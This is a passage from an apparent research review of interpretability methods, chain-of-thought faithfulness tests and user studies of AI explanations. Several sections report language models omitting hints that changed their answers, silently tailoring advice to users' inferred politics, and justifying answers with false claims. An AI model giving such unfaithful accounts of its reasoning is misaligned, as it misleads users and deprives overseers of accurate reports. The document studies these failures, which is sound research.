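The two contradictory accounts that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite concern networks that combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two of these rearrangements and has to output the one that has the same effect as doing both in order. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and others proposed that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) argued instead that they sort rearrangements into families, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and reach the answer by ruling families out.

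The evidence for the families included experiments that altered the network's internal activity. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these experiments on a network that the account could not fit, and the results still favoured the account. An explanation can therefore pass such tests without being right, although failing them would be strong evidence against it.

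Wu and colleagues turned to a stricter test, compact proofs, introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it performs well. Such a proof uses the explanation to simplify the network and assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out reduces performance as much as it could. The explanation is scored separately on how short the proof is and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy.

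Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The explanation is that an attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| the network's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
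| the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The shortest proof is about 67 million times shorter than the longest, but it guarantees much less. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely, so the test seems sensitive to faithfulness. The main obstacle is small unexplained errors, because a proof that assumes the worst case for each one can end up guaranteeing nothing, even if the errors mostly cancel out in the real network.

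Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the rearrangement task. Proofs based on the families account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of them. Proofs based on their own account, in which the matrices shuffle a small set of learned vectors, guaranteed 50.4% on average and took about a third of the time needed to run every input. For the 55 networks in which they found no departure from their account, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Many of the others had a structure that the account didn't describe, which Wu and colleagues noticed only because the proofs had failed.

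An explanation can yield a guarantee of 0% without being false. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties that the two older accounts attributed to single neurons, and the new account implies both sets of properties. The older accounts were incomplete, and they contradicted each other only in how they filled the gaps. A good explanation can also yield a weak guarantee because someone translated it into a proof badly. A successful compact proof is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed one is only weak evidence against it. So far, compact proofs have succeeded only on very small networks.

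### How many explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently read as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", in 535.8 ways.

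The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activity had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow these down to one.

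Some of these explanations pass only because the test is weak. A circuit counted as perfect if it worked on its own, which shows that it is faithful but not that it is complete. In the bank's network, 14 of the 32 possible sets of parts pass that test, but only the set containing both paths and nothing else is also complete and minimal. Even a stricter test of the circuit would not show which of several hundred interpretations of its units is right.

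In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the name task with all other connections set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the two circuits combined. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Redundant paths can't easily explain this result, because if one circuit were simply a backup for the other, the model should cope with losing either.

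Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many distinct mechanisms for the task, with little overlap between them. One circuit they found has only three connections, and searches that excluded any one of these still found good circuits. However, a search over some 32,000 connections may instead assemble a mechanism that works in isolation but plays no distinct role in the intact model. Setting everything else to zero makes this more likely, because the remaining parts then receive activity unlike what they normally get.

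Other work suggests that the number of alternatives varies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in three families of language models. It found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

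Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But an auditor who finds a circuit that approves loans without using the applicant's sex can't conclude that the network ignores sex, because another circuit that uses it may be contributing to the same decisions.

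### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ratings

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated four methods on the explanatory virtues they had drawn from philosophy. One of the four is clustering, which sorts inputs or internal activity into groups and treats a typical member as a guide to the rest. Each rating states whether a method takes a virtue into account well, moderately or poorly. Three of the virtues give a sense of the results:

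| Virtue | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a causal mechanism | poorly | moderately | well | well |
| Makes testable claims | well | well | well | well |
| Appeals to general laws | poorly | poorly | poorly | moderately |

They also criticise circuit research for explaining one task at a time and paying little attention to parts that several tasks share. They worry that autoencoder explanations are too easy to adjust, since researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason and some active features barely affect the output. They consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards accuracy and simplicity directly.

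These ratings are the judgement of two researchers using their own scoring guide. They did not measure the virtues in a sample of explanations or report whether other raters would agree. Both helped develop methods they rate. Ayonrinde worked on description length for autoencoders, and Jaburi worked on the compact proofs for rearrangement networks. They therefore have expert knowledge of these methods, but also a reason to rate them favourably.

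The ratings also reflect what a method aims for, which may differ from what it achieves. Circuits rate well on causal mechanism because researchers test them by intervening, but researchers have found two nearly separate circuits for the same task in GPT-2. Compact proofs check explanations but don't find them, so a high rating doesn't make them an alternative to the other three methods. The criticisms are more useful than the ratings because other researchers can test the criticisms, for example by removing an autoencoder's active features one at a time and measuring how much the output changes.

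## Tests of the explanations language models give of themselves

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a reply in seconds, whereas finding a circuit takes researchers many experiments. The model generates this self-explanation word by word, as it did the answer, and no step in that process checks the explanation against what led to the answer. Attributions and circuits, by contrast, come from procedures that run or inspect the model.

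Training makes self-explanations plausible. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that developers optimise language models to give coherent, helpful responses, and that the models tend to agree with people. Training may also discourage honest explanations. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used GPT-4o to grade responses, as a stand-in for the reward models that developers use in training. GPT-4o gave higher marks to responses that left out an influence on the answer than to responses that mentioned it.

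Some self-explanations come after the answer. Others are chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A chain of thought can affect the answer but still omit something that decided it.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up a language model's real reasons, but a tester can supply one and see whether the explanation mentions it. This hint test has two steps:

1. Ask a question with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Keep the cases where the hint switches the model to the hinted answer.
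2. Check whether the explanation acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer. A second language model usually does the checking.

One of Chua and Evans's questions is which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly chooses the Mississippian culture. When the hint is that a professor favours the Hohokam, the model writes in one response that it is deferring to the professor, and in another that the Hohokam built the mounds. The second claim is false, but it would convince a reader who didn't know the answer.

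Miles Turpin and others introduced the test in 2023. Chua and Evans report that the models of that time, such as GPT-3.5, did badly on it, justifying the hinted answer without mentioning the hint at all. In 2025, Chua and Evans tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. These acknowledged hints more often than other models, though still far from always:

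| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer the model supposedly gave earlier | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Models also switched answers by chance or because of small changes in wording, but only 1% to 5% of the time, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when given the hints. The hints therefore probably caused most of the switches that followed them.

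Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and others used six types of hint and found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026) reports these figures in *Lie to Me* and extends the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training type predicted the rate better than model size did. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer learns much less. As with other measures of faithfulness, the rates also depend on which program checks for acknowledgements.

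The hint can also come from outside the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, before asking for advice on something like a county vote on resettling refugees. The preference was either stated or implied, and the information came from the user's message or from a tool, such as one that fetches emails. A chain of thought passed only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, because it could mention the preference without disclosing that the answer followed it.

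All 15 models admitted tailoring their answers less often when the information came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated. A model that follows the preference in half its answers and admits it in 60% of those tailors 20% of all its answers silently. Silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools than with user messages. Telling models to state how each source had shaped their answers narrowed this gap for seven of them, but for four of the seven this was mainly because silent tailoring in response to user messages increased.

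A hint test can only detect that an explanation omits an influence if the tester thought of that influence. If a language model assessing loans favours applicants with certain surnames without saying so, a test that uses a professor's opinion as the hint won't reveal it. The usual score also ignores explanations that attribute the answer to a hint that had no effect. *CRoS* (2026), for example, counts only cases where the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one given in the hint. It uses open-ended questions so that the model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

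### When an omission is acceptable

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since no explanation mentions everything that affected an answer. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. When they replaced each failed chain of thought with an ellipsis, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so in those cases the reasoning had helped to produce the answer. But reasoning can help to produce an answer and still misstate why the model reached it.

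Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question and measured how often at least one of k responses acknowledged the hint. They argue that a model that omits the hint only for brevity should mention it in some of the other responses. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model's rate approached 90% for k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was black squares or was hidden in formatting code, generating more responses made little difference.

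The 90% figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a user normally reads only one response. Even if each response has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 89% of the time.

Contrastiveness is a better way to decide which omissions matter. The tester knows the foil, which is the answer the model gives without the hint, and knows that the hint made the difference. An explanation can leave out the model's knowledge of archaeology, which was there in both cases, but if it leaves out the professor, it doesn't explain why the model chose the Hohokam rather than the Mississippians. Chua and Evans apply nearly this standard. To pass their test, a response has to suggest that the model would have chosen differently without the hint, not just repeat the hint.

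### Predicting answers to related questions

Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models fall for fewer hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that doesn't need hints. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The test works as follows:

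1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case and answer and predicts what the first model will answer in the new case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

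The score is called normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, meaning that they removed 30% of its errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

Suppose a language model makes the same loan decisions as our table. A predictor knows that the model approved our applicant and assumes that a high income is enough. The predictor then predicts the model's decisions on four other realistic files, which differ from hers in one or two features. Three predictions are right, but the predictor wrongly expects the model to approve her brother, who never repaid his missed payment. The explanation "You have a high income and no unpaid missed payment" would correct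 that mistake, for a gain of 1. The plausible but false explanation "Your high income made up for your missed payment" would not correct it, so its gain would be 0.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on medicine, business, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved predictions when results were averaged over five predictors. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was largest for predictions about diabetes (42.8%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

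Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the smallest models had the highest rates. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contradicting that principle and again choosing the option that killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

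Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
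| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. A model's own explanations have a consistent but small advantage, since an outsider's explanations provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning that different models share, or from the outsider working out a likely reason for the answer.

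An explanation can also predict well and be false, like the surrogate that used company pensions in place of income. Mayne and colleagues took their similar cases from real data to keep them realistic, but this also kept correlations like the one between pensions and income. A high gain is therefore good evidence that an explanation helps predict similar cases, but weaker evidence that it is faithful.

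The predictors were language models, which may use explanations differently from people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human participants and tells them to predict "the robot's answer" instead of giving the answer they think is right.

### Explaining behaviour found in ordinary use

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that looks for surprising behaviour in real conversations and then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model.

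This partly removes the main limit of hint tests, because no one has to plant the cause in advance. The system still has to guess which edit to try, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of its written explanations are probably partly wrong. They therefore score predictions only against the measured effects of edits. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifts by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency shifts by at most 15.

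They used these edits to test three tools that read a network's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None helped a predictor do better than it did with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported. They trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. This suggests that a model trained on enough examples of another model's behaviour can make up for any lack of inside knowledge, at least with models of this size. The result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because here each model had learned from many examples of the other's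 behaviour.

### Counterfactuals written by the model

A model can also write its own counterfactual explanations, and running the model once more is enough to test one. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model then made the smallest edit it expected to reverse its answer, and classified the edited text.

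The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the correlation between size and success was 0.87. Larger models also made a larger share of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label.

When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify the key evidence first, the edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked, but they reversed the answer less often. The explanations looked better by human standards but were less faithful, so asking a model to think about its reasons doesn't necessarily make its explanation truer.

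Even an edit that succeeds in reversing the decision may not isolate what made the difference. Our applicant's model would refuse an empty file, so deleting everything from her file reverses the decision. Deleting only the repayment also reverses it, and she learns much more from that edit. A success rate therefore needs to be reported with a measure of the edit's size, which Kalyvas and colleagues provide.

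### Training for faithful explanations

Researchers who can score faithfulness can also train models to improve the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, add a hint to a question and have a second model predict, from the resulting chain of thought, what the first model would have answered without the hint. Training rewards chains of thought that lead to a correct prediction. When a chain of thought leads to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrites it to disclose the hint's influence, and the rewritten version becomes a training example. The training still allows the model to follow hints if its chain of thought discloses that it did.

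The main score is √(recall × specificity), where recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the second model identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not hint-driven. If the second model attributed every answer to the hint, it would have perfect recall but zero specificity, so the score would be zero. Training improved the score by about 35 percentage points, but it improved the second model's accuracy at predicting answers to more general related questions by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints against an answer, so the models may have learned to report one type of influence more than they learned to explain themselves in general.

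In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or someone's opinion into a question. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. Adding "secretly" might change its answer from being helpful to taking credit. The model gets a reward if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't. The final measure is the correlation, across many questions, between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation.

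For inserted words, this correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for one small model and 0.404 for another. For inserted opinions, the reported figures are 0.664 and 0.607, but the paper gives the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake. After training on words, the first model's correlation on opinions was only 0.178, and training on opinions didn't help with words. Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions were influential before training began, and they acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the model's answers shifting to match those labels.

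The other training method taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, but their explanations still did not mention the insertions. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap. Training models to predict the effects of edits worked well on new conversations and on hints, but training them to write explanations gave mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

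### Answers that vary between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. They start from the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind such tests, and give a reason why each fails:

1. The same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice, so one run is not enough to show how it reasons.
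2. A trivial change, such as removing a comma, can change the answer, so a tester can't assume that similar prompts lead to similar reasoning.
3. A model may keep its answer after the tester removes the relevant words, because it falls back on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer, or respond to the strangeness of the altered text.

Running each version once can mislead a tester because a language model's decisions can vary between runs. Suppose a model approves our applicant in 90% of runs, but in only 30% when the repayment is missing. A tester who runs each version once will see an approval followed by a refusal only 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). If the tester instead removes a detail that has no effect, the two decisions will still differ 18% of the time by chance. Thirty runs of each version would make the repayment's effect clear, with about 27 approvals expected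 when it is included and 9 when it is missing.

Repeated runs answer much of this objection but require more computation. Karvonen and colleagues already use them, and *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting a model at different points in its reasoning to trace how an unmentioned hint shifts the distribution of answers. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much variation between runs had affected their scores. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for another. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. This variation accounts for about a third of the first model's shortfall from 100% and about a seventh of the second's.

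The other two problems are harder to remove. Using real cases, as Mayne and colleagues do, avoids strange inputs. Karvonen and colleagues filter out behaviour that changes with trivial rewording, so their results cover only behaviour with a fairly clear cause. If a model's answer depended on a comma, a faithful explanation would have to mention the comma, and few testers would think to look for that. On the third problem, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that when an answer stays the same after its supposed reasons are removed, this can itself be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

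Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers measure variation between runs and sensitivity to wording separately, and also judge whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make informed decisions. For instance, a medical model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor, who can check the evidence whether or not it drove the model's output. But an applicant deciding what to change before she reapplies needs to know what drove the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so judging actionability doesn't remove the need to test faithfulness. Their paper is an opinion piece and doesn't test the proposal.

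Variation also makes consistency harder to judge. Two explanations can use different words for the same reason, so testers should compare the causes they cite or the predictions they support. One explanation may cite the applicant's income and another her repayment, and both can be true because she needed both. But if one describes the repayment as decisive and another describes it as irrelevant, at least one is wrong, unless the model reached its decision differently each time. Consistent explanations can also be false, since a model that has learned a plausible justification can repeat it on every run.

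## Experiments with people who use AI explanations

Tests on models can show whether an explanation is true, but finding out how people use it requires experiments with people. In a typical experiment, people work on a task with help from an AI system and are randomly assigned to see one kind of explanation or none. The groups may then differ in what they feel, know or do. If the differences are larger than chance would produce, the explanations are probably the cause.

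### What the experiments measure

A loan officer who works with the loan model could benefit from explanations in at least five ways:

| Outcome | Usual measure | Good result for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | ratings of satisfaction | She is happy with the explanations |
| Trust | ratings, or how often people follow the model | She relies on the model when it is right |
| Felt understanding | ratings | She thinks she knows how the model works |
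| Ability to predict the model | guesses about its output in new cases | She expects it to refuse the applicant's brother |
| Quality of decisions | share of correct decisions | She lends to people who repay |

Questionnaires are the easiest of these measures to use. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent". Testing what people have learned takes more work. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) explains why certain cacti count as slow-growing, then tests people on six new cacti without explanations.

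An explanation can improve one outcome without improving another. A loan officer who has memorised the model's table of scores can predict every decision, but she can't spot its mistakes unless she also knows which borrowers repay. If she trusts the model more, she will follow it more often, which improves her decisions when it is right and worsens them when it is wrong. She may also feel that she understands the model just because its explanations are easy to read.

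*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measured the gap between people's sense that they understand an AI and their ability to predict it, by varying how correct the explanations were. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness, but participants' ability to predict the AI fell more steeply. Their ratings of their own understanding tracked that ability only when the explanations were fully correct and the participants were already predicting well.

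Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether explanations increase trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust ratings rose when a system that suggests which settings to try next gave explanations, whether in pictures, rules or prose. Ratings of how understandable and predictable the system seemed did not consistently rise. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations did not increase reported trust in any of three classifiers. For the classifier with 76% accuracy, low-fidelity explanations reduced trust, while high-fidelity ones made no significant difference.

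### Contrastive and full explanations

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested contrastive explanations of software agents that act on beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it picked up its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation has only two parts, that its own card was available and that the agent prefers to use its own.

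Winikoff recruited 161 people online and analysed the answers of 104. They read three scenarios about each of two simulated systems, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios.

Their preferences depended on the scenario. People preferred the contrastive explanation in the first two and the full explanation in the next two, and had no significant preference in the last two. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations or their level of detail. But on a five-point scale, people who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more:

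| System | Median trust, contrastive | Median trust, full |
|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 |

Contrastive explanations also increased felt understanding in one of the six scenarios, and confidence that the system had acted correctly in two.

Neither kind of explanation significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. The medians without an explanation were 3.33 and 3.5. The paper seems to swap the two systems here, but both figures are higher than either median for full explanations. In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw a full one. Contrastive explanations may therefore do better than full ones because they avoid the harm of long explanations. Since they were also shorter, the experiment can't separate the effect of contrast from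 that of length.

Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation disappoints people when its foil is something they never expected. In the third scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that applied to both methods. Anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have needed that fact. Winikoff's suggestion is plausible and fits Lipton's account of foils, but he made it after seeing the results and did not test it by changing the foil. He advises letting users state the foil.

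*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) also found that the benefit of a contrast depended on its content. Contrastive explanations of a robot's actions increased trust when they included what an action was responsible for, but making them selective reduced trust.

### Predicting the user's foil

If a system can't ask users what they expected, it can try to predict it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this approach in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). They trained a simple model on earlier participants' choices to predict what a typical person would choose. The 628 people in the main experiment had to pick the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For example, the AI suggests pilates for Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more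 flexible. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, while the contrastive one says that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with the AI's help, then five more alone. Their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, measured how much they had learned.

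| Group | Correct afterwards, alone | Correct during the 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 56% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 57% |

Contrasts with the predicted choice taught people significantly more than one-sided explanations, but the gain was less than half a question out of five. They did not significantly change accuracy while the AI was helping. A fifth group, whose foils were random exercises, got 41% right afterwards. The advantage of a predicted foil over a random one fell just short of significance, so there is only suggestive evidence that a good foil matters. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of a character's needs.

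When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people followed it in 58% of answers both with one-sided explanations and with predicted foils, so the contrasts did not protect them from bad advice. This may be partly because the foil was then an even worse exercise, which made the wrong suggestion look better by comparison. Across the groups with AI, people who felt closer to the AI (a measure that included trust) were more accurate overall but also followed more of its mistakes. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

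In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people learned about exercise from the explanations, but not about the AI. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and used a language model to write the explanations and add facts about the exercises. Similarly, a loan officer could learn from explanations that borrowers who repay a missed payment are good risks, without learning how the bank's model works.

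In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) showed four experienced ship's officers videos of an automatic system avoiding collisions. The system compared its proposed course with the original route and one alternative, as foils. The officers rated the comparisons as useful, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. One officer ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the plotted course was clear enough, while another thought they would help when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. The study had only four participants and no group without explanations, so it is more a source of design ideas than evidence of a benefit. Jose and colleagues also warn that the officers may have liked the explanations partly because they were new.

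Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people to rank explanations of puzzling events in a smart home or office. A causal explanation might be that the lights are at 70% because only one person is in the room. The counterfactual version would be that the lights would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector. Neither type was the clear favourite overall. People preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change something. They found the causal wording much clearer (4.24 against 2.94 out of 5), but rated the content of both types about equally useful. The participants were personal contacts of the researchers, and they looked at slides instead of trying to control a real room.

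### How much to show

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of these studies, with four experiments and 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up the value of each feature. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model could cause differences between these groups.

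People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, even though following it exactly would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment they also reported more confidence in the model, but this did not change how closely they followed its advice.

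Seeing the formula made it harder to catch a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when people were shown a note that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight parts of the formula were the worst at predicting the model's prices, worse even than people who saw no formula.

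The formula was the whole model, so unfaithfulness can't explain these failures. The results support using sparsity to help people predict what a model will do, but give little reason to expect that it will improve their decisions. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also found no evidence that the number of features shown affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), however, describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed people's responses and lowered their satisfaction.

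A counterfactual explanation can give a single value, such as an income of $52,000 that would have been enough for a loan, or a range of such values. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared both types with feature scores and with no explanation. Only ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model and the trust they showed in their behaviour, compared with no explanation. This doesn't prove that ranges are better than single values, which may have only just missed significance.

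A designer has to choose which features to show, as well as how many. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that highlighted words. A second program learned from a small sample of human input which words people considered relevant, and gave those words priority. In the first experiment, each of the 118 participants gave this input by criticising the AI's highlights or picking words freely. In the second, which had 161 participants, the input came from a panel of similar users.

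Lai and colleagues found evidence that selection improved decisions and made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. It also consistently made people feel they understood more. People who gave their own input reported a higher workload but found the AI more useful, so some of the benefit may have come from having a say in the explanation rather than from the selection.

The selected words also matched the true sentiment of the reviews better, so they may have helped by giving people information about the review rather than about the AI. This is useful to someone judging reviews but risky for an auditor. Loan officers choosing the relevant features in our applicant's file might well leave out the odd effect of her missed payment, which an auditor needs to see. Lai and colleagues say that other uses may call for selecting features that are abnormal or that people can change,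 but they tested only selection by relevance.

### Empty explanations

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives the reader no useful information. The term comes from a 1978 psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and others. Researchers use placebic explanations as a control because people may respond well to any explanation, even an empty one.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used this control in an experiment on learning chess tactics. When people made a mistake during practice, an AI agent recommended a move. One group saw only the move. A second group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group instead saw an actionable explanation with the move, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help. Scores were higher for solving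 puzzles faster and trying fewer moves.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
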